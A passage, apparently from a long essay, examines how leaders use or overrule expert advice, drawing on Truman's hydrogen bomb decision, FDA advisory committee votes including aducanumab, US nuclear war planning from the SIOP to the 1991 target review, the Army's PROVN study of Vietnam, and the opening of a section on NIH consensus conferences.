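President Harry Truman also had advice from outside the committee. Three of the Commission's five members sided with the committee, but commissioner Lewis Strauss pressed for the hydrogen bomb, as did Senator McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be intolerable for only the Soviet Union to have it. Truman referred the question to Dean Acheson, his secretary of state, Louis Johnson, his defence secretary, and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman. They recommended finding out whether the weapon was feasible, although Lilienthal voiced strong reservations.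 On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had directed the Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

The January order authorised less than the all-out effort the committee had opposed, but it ruled out the renunciation the members wanted. A larger programme followed within weeks.

Truman could accept the committee's physics and still overrule its advice. Its estimate of a better than even chance of success within five years was, if anything, a reason to worry that Soviet scientists could succeed too. The estimate was also believable, as Sobel and Crawford's model suggests, because members who wanted to stop the weapon would have helped their case by calling it impossible, and they didn't. Truman rejected their judgement of morality, world opinion and Soviet behaviour, on which physicists had less claim to special knowledge.

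The technical forecast proved correct. American scientists came up with a new design idea in 1951 and tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The majority's forecast about the Soviet Union was less accurate. They had said it was by no means certain to produce such a weapon within a decade, but Soviet scientists tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a fully thermonuclear one in November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who helped design them, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the majority's hope of limiting war by example was mistaken.

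Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, defended the committee in *The Advisors* (1976), arguing that the United States could have waited safely. Its large stock of atomic bombs would have deterred an attack, and if the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb first, American scientists could have caught up before the lead mattered. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was no more powerful than the largest American fission bomb.

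York and Sakharov can both be right, in which case restraint would have done little harm but also achieved little. Truman could not know in January 1950 how large the Soviet lead might become if he waited. Given what he knew, rejecting the committee's advice was reasonable. The advice was reasonable too, because the members put more weight on the harm the weapon itself could do.

### How often the FDA follows its committees

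The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine, has made hundreds of comparable decisions. It can ask a committee of outside experts a question, which they discuss in public and usually vote on, but the agency does not have to follow the vote.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They compared the committees' votes with the FDA's decisions one year after each vote and again in November 2022.

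| Committee's vote | FDA action that agreed with it | After one year | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a new drug | Approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against a new drug | Did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| For a new use of an existing drug | Approved | 31 of 36 (86%) | 33 of 36 (92%) |
| Against a new use | Did not approve | 18 of 21 (86%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |

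The totals for new drugs fall slightly in the last column because the researchers dropped votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced.

By 2022, the agency had approved a third of the drugs that a committee had voted against, but this overstates how often it overruled its advisers. Approval took a median of 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one, so new trial results may have arrived in the meantime. For six drugs, the agency consulted a committee again and got a favourable vote. More often, it approved the drug without asking the advisers about the new evidence.

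An earlier study seems to contradict this pattern. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, looked at 376 voting meetings on drugs, devices and other products from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the advice in 22% of cases, and in three-quarters of these it was stricter than the committee.

The two results are consistent when the time limit is the same. In Daval and colleagues' figures, after one year the agency had not approved 22 new drugs that received a favourable vote and had approved eight that received an unfavourable one, so the agency was also stricter than the committee in 73% of the disagreements. Most of the 22 were delays, since only five drugs with favourable votes remained unapproved by 2022. One explanation from Zhang and colleagues, reported in BioWorld's *FDA to advisory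 committees*, is that a committee has to vote on the day with the evidence in front of it, while the agency can ask the company for more studies and wait. A decision maker who can wait for more evidence can sensibly do so even when the experts are right about the evidence so far.

The studies' results differ more on safety measures, such as new warnings. In the 2008–2015 sample, the agency departed from 48% of safety recommendations, nearly always by doing less than the committee wanted. Daval and colleagues found that it followed 23 of 26 such recommendations. Both samples are small and cover different products, so neither gives a reliable general rate.

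High agreement does not prove that the votes influenced anyone. Votes and decisions on new drugs matched 86% of the time after one year. If they had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 55% of the time, because most of both were favourable. But the agency's staff and the committee read the same trial results, and competent readers often agree without persuading each other. Daval and colleagues also mention that the agency might arrange a committee to favour the decision it wants.

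One sign of such arranging would be that members whom the agency picks for a single meeting side with it more often than members with fixed terms. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups in 88 meetings. The agency's later action matched the majority view of the temporary members in 87.5% of meetings and that of the permanent members in 80.7%. This gap could easily be due to chance, so the study gives little support to the suspicion, but the study is too small to rule it out.

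Zhang and colleagues found that the agency was less likely to disagree with the committee when the committee was more united. Officials may give more weight to a clear vote, or clear evidence may lead both the committee members and the agency to the same conclusion.

### Aducanumab

The best-known exception is aducanumab, an antibody that Biogen developed for Alzheimer's disease and sold as Aduhelm. It removes amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted failure. Fuller data showed that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other.

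In November 2020, the FDA's committee mainly considered whether the successful trial, in light of everything else, could serve as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven members voted no and the last was uncertain. Among the agency's own reviewers, the neurology office was favourable and a statistical reviewer was opposed.

In June 2021 the agency approved the drug on different grounds. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it affects a marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a further trial. The agency used plaque as the marker, though officials had told the committee that they were not using it in this way, so the members never voted on the basis for the approval.

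Three committee members resigned. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* quotes one of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, as saying the decision might be the worst FDA approval he could remember. Kesselheim later studied how the agency uses its committees and co-authored the paper by Daval and colleagues. He has a stake in the dispute, but the paper's counts come from public records that anyone can check.

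In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. In December a congressional investigation reported that the FDA's dealings with Biogen had been irregular. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would give up the drug and end the follow-up trial, citing a change in priorities.

The trial that could have shown whether the committee was right was therefore never finished. The agency's decision to rely on plaque reduction looks better than it did in 2021, since a similar antibody, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial and won full approval in 2023 after a unanimous committee vote. But the committee was asked whether Biogen had shown that aducanumab worked, and a later result for another drug does not answer that question.

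### When the agency stops asking

Leaders can also avoid overruling advisers by not consulting them. Daval and colleagues found that the drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but 18 times in 2021. *Unwanted advice*, a 2022 study prompted by the aducanumab dispute, found that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. A high rate of agreement means less if officials convene committees only when they expect no trouble.

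The FDA's use of advisory committees, already in decline, nearly stopped in 2025. According to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*, Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for biological medicines, sharply cut back the committees soon after arriving that spring. No committee reviewed a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026.

That day's meeting considered camizestrant, a breast cancer drug from AstraZeneca. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that the experts voted 6–3 against it, mainly because the trial had not shown that patients lived longer. Both the FDA and the company had told them that the trial was too small to show this reliably. The FDA approved the drug anyway, and BioSpace notes in *AstraZeneca’s SERD pill overcomes adcomm defeat to win FDA nod* that the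 drug had cut the risk of death or progression by 56%.

Makary and Prasad left in the spring of 2026, and their temporary successors wanted more meetings. One of these meetings provides unusually direct evidence that a committee influenced a decision. In July, a committee voted 10–3 for Tudriqev, a modified virus for treating melanoma that the agency had rejected twice. BioSpace's *Replimune's melanoma drug would have been rejected again* describes an internal memo showing that the primary reviewers wanted to reject it a third time. A senior official overruled them, citing the committee's advice.

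It is harder to say whether the vote changed that official's mind or gave him support for a decision he already favoured. The agency approved the drug a week after the meeting. BioSpace's *Third time’s the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight* reports that the meeting was so close to the decision deadline that observers wondered whether the agency had already decided.

A day before the Tudriqev vote, advisers voted 9–3 against deramiocel, a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the agency rejected it in November. Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, reports that the agency also accused the maker of serious data integrity violations, so it might well have refused approval whatever the committee said. The company stands by its data.

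Membership is also unsettled. BioSpace reported before the July meetings that the committee for cell and gene therapies had only four standing members, and that the agency could name participants as late as two days beforehand. That would give officials considerable control over who votes, though it does not show that they misused it. In September the FDA (2026) opened a national search for new members across its committees. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that the agency had another acting head by 1 December. Within two years, the committees' access to decisions had changed, largely as the people in charge changed.

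### Symbolic use and honest disagreement

In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Martha Feldman and James March noted that organisations gather far more information than they use, and ask for more while ignoring what they already have. They argued that because people expect good decisions to rest on information, collecting it signals that the decision maker is competent. A leader can therefore benefit from having a panel without reading its report.

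In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), Christina Boswell, a political scientist who studied research on immigration policy, distinguishes two reasons for using experts. An organisation may keep them to strengthen its general authority, which she calls the legitimising function. It may also use them to support a particular position in a dispute, which she calls the substantiating function. Citing the 10–3 vote against the FDA's own reviewers could be an example of the substantiating function.

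Both functions are symbolic uses of expertise, and the advice may be right in either case. In honest disagreement, the leader is open to persuasion but refuses for reasons the advice failed to answer. A single refusal or acceptance doesn't show whether the use was symbolic, because that depends on whether different advice could have led to a different decision.

Nobody can observe what an institution would have decided without its advisers, but records can help show whether the advice mattered. Dated drafts may show that officials had settled the decision before the panel met. A series of cases is better evidence, especially if it includes cases where staff and advisers disagreed. If the institution follows its advisers only when they support what its leaders already wanted, the consultation is probably symbolic. The advice has had some effect if the institution sometimes gives up a preferred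 course after an unfavourable vote.

The 2026 review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* attributes motives to the FDA that its cited evidence does not establish. Citing Daval and colleagues, it says that the FDA uses committees to confer legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. Daval and colleagues counted meetings, votes and decisions. Their figures are consistent with that motive, but also with the FDA wanting to save time and thinking the new data are clear.

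The questions officials ask advisers can also suggest whether they want advice or want to make a decision look sound. In the aducanumab case, officials asked the committee about one argument and relied on another, so the committee had no chance to change their minds about the argument that mattered. But a public vote that was likely to go against the drug was a poor way to make the decision look sound.

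Leaders can also use advice symbolically only if others know about it. The 1949 report was secret, so Truman could not have used it to reassure the public, and the committee's agreement could benefit him only by helping him decide. His decision looks more like honest disagreement than symbolic use, though he never publicly answered the committee's arguments.

Written reasons make the distinction easier to test, which is one argument for a duty to respond. Outsiders can check a statement like "We will approve the drug if a second trial shows slower decline" once the trial results are published, whereas "We considered the panel's views" would fit any decision. They could apply the same test to how a private company treats its advisers, such as OpenAI's well-being council, if the company published the advice and its reply.

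## How operating units keep their own doctrine in nuclear targeting and Vietnam

A leader who accepts advice still depends on other people to carry it out. In a 1977 article, the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why staff often continue as before. Schools, hospitals and government agencies need money and goodwill from outsiders, who expect a well-run organisation to have certain features, such as a planning office or an evaluation programme. An organisation gains support by adopting these even if they do nothing for its work. Some get in the way of the work, and different outsiders may have conflicting expectations.

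Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations cope by decoupling their formal policies from what staff actually do. Managers keep goals vague and inspect little, staff use their own judgement, and everyone assumes in good faith that others are doing their jobs properly. Nobody has to lie, and the arrangement can protect good work from a foolish rule. But if outsiders can see only whether a panel's advice was adopted, an organisation can adopt it and change nothing.

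In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished policies that staff don't carry out from those that staff carry out without achieving the policy's aim. For example, nurses may ignore a hospital's hand-washing rule, or they may fill in a hand-washing form after every patient while infections continue at the same rate. Bromley and Powell thought such form-filling was becoming more common, as outsiders increasingly demand proof that organisations follow their own policies.

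The American plan for nuclear war is a hard case for these ideas because presidents had clear authority over it, and its planners had no public to impress, since hardly any outsider could see it. If decoupling happened even there, something other than weak authority or a wish to look good must help explain it.

### From presidential guidance to the target list

The plan was called the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) reconstructs the first version, which took effect in April 1961, from declassified papers. A full pre-emptive strike would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. President Eisenhower said that his first report on the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". The Pentagon's leaders still approved it in late 1960, with his support.

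GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet from Congress's audit agency, sets out how a president's wishes were supposed to reach the plan:

1. The president signs a directive on objectives, which is usually quite broad.
2. The defence secretary's office turns it into a targeting policy of roughly 15 pages.
3. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, issues about 250 pages of more detailed guidance.
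4. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff writes the plan itself, which takes about 18 months.

Only the planners at step 4 decided which installations to hit and which weapon to use on each. Their director also headed Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that would fly most of the missions. The auditors had to rely on what officials told them for much of this, because the Pentagon didn't let them see the policy documents or the details of the plans.

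Planners could enlarge an attack without disobeying anyone. They had to meet a required "damage expectancy", the chance that the weapons aimed at a target would arrive, detonate and do the intended damage. If one weapon has a 70% chance of destroying a target, two weapons that succeed or fail independently have a $1 - 0.3^2$, or 91%, chance, which meets a 90% requirement. If a cautious planner puts the chance for one weapon at 60%, two weapons give only 84%, and the target needs a third, which increases the number of weapons by half.

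GAO found that planners made conservative estimates because they wanted to be sure of meeting their objectives. The 1961 plan's criteria called for three 80-kiloton weapons against a city like Nagasaki. The bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had a yield of 22 kilotons.

### The five options

Kennedy's administration wanted the president to have more choice in a nuclear war. The Joint Chiefs agreed to add options that struck only military targets, but were reluctant to change the war plan's character. One insider later described the revised version as "five choices for massive retaliation".

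*To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) reports that, as of 1971, planners sorted targets into three groups. Alpha covered nuclear forces outside cities, along with the main military and political command centres. Bravo covered conventional forces outside cities. Charlie covered nuclear forces inside cities and 70% of urban industry.

| Option | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
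|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Alpha | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive | Alpha and Bravo | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | Alpha, Bravo and Charlie | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | Alpha, Bravo and Charlie | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Retaliatory | Alpha and Bravo | 3,200 | 2,100 |

The smallest options still used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. A president could also order planners to spare particular countries, but sparing China would have removed only about 600 weapons from the largest option, leaving about 3,600.

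The planners had given Kennedy's successors a choice of attacks, as the policy required, but the choice didn't serve its purpose of giving a president an option short of catastrophe. This fits Bromley and Powell's idea of a policy that staff carry out without achieving its aim. Three of the five options were for striking first, and a year later Nixon signed a treaty that the arms controllers hoped would promote strategic stability.

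SAC had sensible reasons for its own doctrine. Its planners had to get thousands of bombers and missiles to their targets without the weapons interfering with one another, after an attack that might have destroyed many of them. Removing parts of such a plan at short notice could disrupt the rest. Pentagon officials similarly told GAO that they made large changes only once a year because mid-year changes could make the plan "unworkable".

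### Kissinger asks for something smaller

Henry Kissinger argued for limited nuclear war in a 1957 book, while he was at Harvard. In January 1969, a week after Nixon took office with Kissinger as his national security assistant, the two men heard a briefing on the SIOP. They thought its options were useless in a crisis over Berlin or the Middle East, because no adversary would believe a president would choose any of them.

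Analysts at RAND and in the Air Force were already studying an alternative, "selective nuclear operations". General Richard Yudkin told a symposium that September that such strikes would make American commitments to allies more credible. Kissinger's military assistant was enthusiastic about these studies, but Burr could not establish whether Kissinger ever heard of them.

Kissinger asked the Pentagon for ideas. The Joint Chiefs replied in 1969 that the SIOP was fine as it was and that changing it would weaken it. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the covering memo. He then ordered a formal study of how American forces could respond to a limited attack, although the order he signed did not mention the SIOP or smaller options. The study found that American command centres were good at launching a plan prepared in advance but could not be relied on to survive and direct a limited war.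 This was a serious objection because a war can stay limited only if leaders on both sides can still give orders.

In March 1970 Kissinger flew to SAC's headquarters in Nebraska to learn more. General Bruce Holloway, SAC's commander, reported that the briefings had gone well and that his staff had "deliberately" not gone into certain aspects of the plan. Four months later Kissinger complained to Nixon about the "horror strategy", but Nixon showed little enthusiasm for another study.

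The Pentagon began to act in early 1972, when the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked his research chief, John Foster, to lead a panel on targeting. The Foster panel kept the existing attacks as "major" options and added "selective" and "limited" ones, which might stop a war while the damage was still small. If they failed, the larger attacks would aim to prevent the Soviet Union from recovering as a great power. Philip Odeen of Kissinger's staff welcomed the work but warned that its analysis of limited options lacked detail.

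Foster then chaired a second review across several agencies, and on 17 January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, which ordered a wide range of limited options. In April James Schlesinger, by then defence secretary, issued the resulting targeting policy. He set detailed requirements for the larger attacks but described limited options only in general terms. The revised war plan took effect in early 1976, seven years after the first briefing.

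Some officials doubted that limited nuclear strikes would stay limited. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, pointed out that the Soviets could escalate because of a misunderstanding. SAC's next commander, General John Meyer, doubted that they would see an attack of more than a few missiles as limited. In August 1974 a CIA study judged the Soviets less likely to adopt limited strikes between continents than within Europe or against China. Kissinger expected Soviet leaders to look for excuses not to escalate, but he had no way to test this. Experts disagreed about the view he was pressing, and the planners may have been right to doubt it.

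### Two plans for Iran

In 1974, Kissinger asked for a limited nuclear option to deter a Soviet invasion of Iran. The Pentagon proposed using 200 weapons on the southern Soviet Union, which would have killed millions of people. Kissinger rejected the plan as excessive. Six months later, the service chiefs proposed destroying the two main roads into Iran. He rejected that too, because it wouldn't show enough resolve to deter anyone. Radzinsky (2019) retells this story in *Janne Nolan*, drawing on *Guardians of the Arsenal*, a 1989 book by his former colleague, the nuclear policy scholar Janne Nolan.

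Nolan put much of the blame on the civilians, who in her view did not know how to put their abstract concepts into terms planners could use. An officer can't choose targets from an instruction to "show resolve," and one told to block an invasion route could reasonably plan to destroy two roads.

She argued more broadly that presidents try to make nuclear policy through public statements about how the government would use its weapons (declaratory policy), and neglect the forces, plans and command systems that determine what it could do. "Flexible response", the public doctrine from the 1960s onwards, would remain a myth until presidents brought all three into line with their speeches. Radzinsky stresses that she didn't think the gap was deliberate. Politicians care about their careers and legacies, and working through operational plans that will rarely be tested helps with neither.

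The historian Marc Trachtenberg disagreed in a review of Nolan's book, writing that presidents "got pretty much the sort of war plans they wanted". Eisenhower's conduct supports him, since a president frightened of a plan could have refused to approve it. So does Nixon's lack of interest in 1970. But his claim is hard to apply to Kissinger, who spent five years asking for something else. Trachtenberg and Nolan may partly agree about the facts and differ over what "wanted" means, since a president can dislike a plan and still prefer it to a months-long dispute with his generals.

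It is also unclear to what extent the planners were shielding their work, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, or were unable to meet a vague request. Holloway's report to his superiors is direct evidence of shielding, but the Iran plans look more like the result of confusion.

### The posture reviews, 1994 to 2018

After the Cold War, administrations began to publish or summarise their thinking in Nuclear Posture Reviews. Nolan and Radzinsky (2018), in *Continuity From Ambiguity*, compare these reviews to party platforms, which are negotiated by people who disagree and mainly communicate political leaders' views. They argue that none of the most ambitious proposals led to lasting changes in operational capabilities and plans.

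Clinton's 1994 review called for a much smaller arsenal, but also for a "hedge" against renewed competition with Russia. The administration deployed fewer weapons but stored many of the rest, so the total stockpile stayed about the same size well into the 2000s. George W. Bush's officials announced a "New Triad" that would combine nuclear and conventional strike forces with missile defences and a responsive defence industry. Planners never built it into their operations, and Keith Payne, the main drafter of Bush's review, did not return to the idea in his later work. Obama's review promised to reduce the role of nuclear weapons but endorsed the most ambitious modernisation programme in three decades.

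These examples show different kinds of failure. Obama's officials put two conflicting aims into the same document, so no planner could have satisfied both. The New Triad is a better example of decoupling, because the administration adopted a new doctrine and the planners continued their work without using it.

Nolan and Radzinsky also somewhat understate how effective the reviews were. Woolf (2023), in *A New Touchstone for Discussing U.S. Nuclear Policy*, reviews a book in which James Miller, an Obama Pentagon official, describes how early work on the 2009 review established that 1,550 warheads would meet American requirements. That number became the limit in the New START treaty with Russia.

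Nolan and Radzinsky wrote just after the 2018 review appeared, and they expected continuity again. But the Pentagon acted on one of the review's specific proposals, a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, and announced in February 2020 that the Navy had deployed it. A proposal for a specific weapon is easier to carry out than one to reduce the role of nuclear weapons, because Congress can fund the weapon and the Navy can deploy it.

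### The review that changed the target list

In 1991 a small Pentagon team removed well over 1,000 targets, and perhaps more than 2,000, from the US nuclear target list of about 8,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*. About 1,000 of these were in Eastern Europe, where the Warsaw Pact had collapsed. The rest were in the Soviet Union and included reserve airstrips and unmanned command posts that had been doubtful targets from the start. The team also relaxed the rules that had assigned four or more weapons to some targets.

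World events explain much of the reduction in targets. Planners could not easily justify striking a Bulgarian steel mill once Bulgaria was no longer an enemy, and Washington expected a treaty to reduce its arsenal from 12,000 weapons to about 9,000. But the airstrip targets and the overkill rules had been just as wasteful in 1980, before these changes. The cuts inside the Soviet Union are therefore the fairest measure of the review's own effect, and they could number from a few hundred targets to more than a thousand.

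Franklin Miller, a civilian Pentagon official, is central to most accounts. Radzinsky describes him as possibly the first civilian to examine the military's raw targeting data. Miller says planners had kept the data from Pentagon civilians "for decades". His team found that the supposed options all involved thousands of immediate and redundant strikes. The reforms that followed cut the number of weapons required for certain missions from 10,000 to under 6,000. In the book that Woolf reviews, Miller gives the new requirement as 5,888 warheads and says it informed the American position in the treaty talks.

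Accounts differ on who started the targeting review. Radzinsky dates Miller's review to the Reagan years and presents it as civilian oversight overcoming military resistance. A former senior military official told the Los Angeles Times that military leaders, not civilians, had asked for the latest review, because the forces had grown "almost mindlessly" in competition with the Soviets. GAO reported that the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs began it together in November 1989 and that it ended in May 1991. Miller may have started examining the data under Reagan, before the formal review began, so the accounts could be true of different years.

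The team had much better access than Kissinger, who had to rely on briefings from SAC. Its members could see the individual targets and ask why a particular airstrip needed a weapon. They also had strong backing. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, took the time to understand the subject, and Brent Scowcroft, the president's national security adviser, supported him. The Joint Chiefs endorsed the result.

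They also had an ally at SAC. General Lee Butler had pushed for targeting reform while on the Joint Staff, and then took over SAC, where he promised to review every target and every weapon himself. Under Butler, SAC helped carry out the review, which it could have ignored.

The president's directive made little difference to targeting. Nixon issued new guidance in 1974 and got a vague policy on limited options, whereas Miller and Butler changed the target list in 1991 under guidance that Reagan had signed in 1981 and George H. W. Bush had reaffirmed.

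Several of the officials in the book emphasized the trust between civilians and officers who knew each other and the subject. But Woolf adds that experts with less conventional views found a less welcoming environment, which limited the alternatives that planners considered. Miller's team could ask how many weapons each target needed, but an outsider who doubted that the United States should target Soviet forces at all would probably not have gained the same access.

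### The Army's study of Vietnam

In the spring of 1965 General Harold K. Johnson, the US Army's chief of staff, came back from Vietnam with doubts about the war. General William Westmoreland, the American commander there, was relying on attrition, using large "search-and-destroy" operations to find and kill the enemy's main units. Johnson thought this did little to protect villagers and wasted much of the Army's firepower.

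*To Change a War* (Sorley, 1998) describes how Johnson set up a team of ten officers to study the problem. He wanted a historian, an economist and a cultural anthropologist as well as specialists in intelligence and operations. The team worked in a Pentagon sub-basement, and some members travelled to Vietnam. Their study, known as PROVN, appeared in March 1966.

The team's agreement was less independent than its range of skills suggests. Johnson dropped in on the officers and used their drafts in his speeches, and they used ideas he had put forward before the study began. The team also collected questionnaires from several hundred officers who had served in Vietnam, and these were better evidence that he was right. Almost none of those officers recommended large sweeps against the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South.

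The Department of the Army's *A Program for the Pacification and Long-Term Development of South Vietnam* (PROVN) lists 140 specific actions. The officers wrote that the United States had to win the war in the villages, districts and provinces. They wanted "Rural Construction", the programme to secure and develop the countryside, to be the main American and South Vietnamese effort. They also recommended an end to artillery fire in populated areas when nobody was watching where the shells landed.

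Other proposals would have taken power from the people whose support the study needed. The American ambassador would have controlled all US activities in the country, and a civilian programme director would have held equal rank with the military commander. Westmoreland's headquarters would have shrunk, and Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp, the Pacific commander in Hawaii, would have lost his place in the chain of command.

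### Did the command shelve it?

Lieutenant General Vernon Mock, whose office nominally supervised the Army's PROVN study, refused to sign it. The Joint Chiefs were more interested in the limits on bombing North Vietnam, and by custom they didn't interfere with a commander in the field. Colonel Herbert Schandler, who drafted Westmoreland's response, recalled, "We all thought it was great stuff, but we couldn't say that." He wrote instead that the study contained some good ideas and that the command was already carrying out many of them. Westmoreland recommended passing the study to the National Security Council. Phillip Davidson, who later became his intelligence chief, called Westmoreland the study's "executioner" because he could not have accepted it without admitting that his strategy was wrong.

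Much of this story comes from people who wrote the study or admired it, remembering events long afterwards. Andrew Birtle, an Army historian, challenged it in a 2008 article in the Journal of Military History. *Birtle ON PROVN* (Gentile, 2008), a supportive summary by an Army colonel, presents Birtle's case that Westmoreland agreed with most of PROVN's conclusions and that his strategy was largely in line with it. PROVN had accepted that American troops must keep fighting the enemy's large units before pacification could go forward.

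The text of the study supports Birtle well. The officers wrote that the "bulk" of American and allied forces, with selected South Vietnamese units, must go against enemy bases and supply lines. The remainder would help secure the priority areas for Rural Construction, where South Vietnamese forces would be the main military element. This would surprise readers who know the study only through Sorley's quotations, such as the statement that all other military aspects of the war were "secondary" to the battle for the villages.

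*Learning to Forget*, a history of the Army's counterinsurgency doctrine, makes a stronger claim, that PROVN "firmly endorsed" Westmoreland's strategy of attrition. This is slightly overstated, because cutting an enemy's supplies and destroying his bases isn't the same as trying to kill his soldiers faster than he can replace them, though the same battalions might do both.

The officers agreed on a document that could be read in opposite ways. Johnson could read it as a rejection of Westmoreland's war, while Westmoreland's staff could honestly point to passages that described what they were doing. It made 140 recommendations, so a commander could nearly always find some that he was already following.

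Single recommendations are easier to check. In August 1967, some 17 months after PROVN appeared, Johnson asked during a visit to Vietnam how much of the artillery fire was observed, and was told 6%. Such a low figure strongly suggests that the command didn't take the recommendation seriously, though it doesn't prove it, because the figure covers fire in empty jungle as well as in populated areas.

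The proposals for reorganisation were more successful. In November 1966 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, drafted a memorandum to the president that favoured putting more effort into pacification. In 1967 the government placed all American pacification work under one civilian, Robert Komer, an enthusiast for PROVN. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of April 26*, a short official history, states that McNamara failed to act on the study's advice, but that is hard to reconcile with his memorandum and Komer's appointment.

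However, Komer became a deputy to Westmoreland, not to the ambassador. His job resembled that of the programme director PROVN had proposed, but the government put it inside the headquarters whose power PROVN sought to reduce. This may have made the reform easier for the military to accept.

PROVN doesn't fully explain the shift toward pacification either because, as with the Caesarean panel, practice was already moving in the recommended direction. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 8*, a chapter of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, traces a broad recovery in pacification's priority after 1964 and 1965, and three reorganisations of the American mission in 15 months.

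In 1968 General Creighton Abrams replaced Westmoreland. Sorley believes Abrams put PROVN into practice and came close to winning the war. Birtle thinks the change was small, and that Abrams could give more priority to pacification because the Viet Cong had lost so many of their main units in the Tet offensive earlier that year. The National Interest's *The Better War That Never Was*, a critical review of Sorley's work, cites other historians who also found more continuity than change between the two commanders. We can't know what would have happened if Westmoreland had stayed, so the change of commander is weak evidence of what PROVN could have achieved earlier.

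### Who controlled the details

Secrecy protected SAC far more than it protected Westmoreland. The planners who wrote the first SIOP created a special classification category for it, which limited access to people with a need to know, and for years the planners were largely the only ones who understood the plan. PROVN was secret too, but General Johnson sent a summary to every general in the Army. Westmoreland's critics in Washington also had good information. McNamara's own analysts told him in 1966 that attrition could not work, because the enemy could control its losses and replace far more men than the allies could kill.

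SAC and Westmoreland's headquarters both controlled the last stage of planning. McNamara could write that pacification should come first, but Westmoreland's headquarters decided where battalions went each day. SAC likewise chose the targets, even if Nixon ordered limited options. In both cases the people with the detailed knowledge also wrote the official answer to their critics, as the Joint Chiefs did in 1969 and Schandler did in 1966.

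Their subordinates had little reason to contradict them. When McNamara asked how long the war would take, a group of officers on Westmoreland's staff estimated ten years, with half a million Americans and a million Vietnamese. General Donn Starry, then on that staff, recalled that Westmoreland at first refused to send the estimate because it was politically unacceptable. Westmoreland eventually sent it with a disclaimer that the war would be over by the summer of 1967.

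Even General Johnson, who outranked almost everyone involved, considered resigning several times in protest over the war. He stayed because he believed he could do more good in office, but near the end of his life he called his decision to stay a "lapse in moral courage". His reasoning had some merit, since a successor might have dropped PROVN altogether.

Leaders also ran out of time. Four years, the length of a presidential term, passed between the start of the Foster panel and the war plan that followed from it. The Pentagon had three defence secretaries in 1973 alone, and by the time Nixon signed his directive he was preoccupied with the Watergate scandal. He resigned in August 1974, about 18 months before the new plan took effect. Cheney, by contrast, was defence secretary when the later review began in 1989 and was still in office to approve its results.

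## How medical consensus statements met everyday practice

Historians still disagree about how far Westmoreland's troops followed PROVN. It is easier to check whether doctors follow a panel's advice, because hospitals record each patient's treatment. Researchers used these records to test the NIH consensus programme, whose panels issued the recommendations on angina and Caesarean births described earlier. They could count how often doctors followed a recommendation before and after the panel met, which nobody could do for nuclear targeting.

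### How a consensus conference worked

NIH began the programme in 1977, at a time of rapid medical innovation and rising costs. Baratz, in *Background Paper for the Committee to Improve the NIH Consensus Development Program*, describes a three-day conference that borrowed from the scientific meeting, the courtroom and the town meeting. It usually took 12 to 15 months to plan and hold:

1. NIH chose a topic on which doctors disagreed, or on which practice seemed to lag behind research, provided that there was enough evidence to answer the question.
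2. A planning committee wrote four to six questions and proposed the speakers and the panel.
3. NIH searched the literature to exclude panellists who had published a position on the topic. Panels included researchers, practising clinicians, statisticians and members of the public, such as patients and lawyers.
4. Speakers presented evidence for a day and a half to the panel and an audience of 200 to 1,100 people, who could question them.
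5. The panel met in private on the second evening until it agreed on a statement, sometimes in the early hours of the morning.
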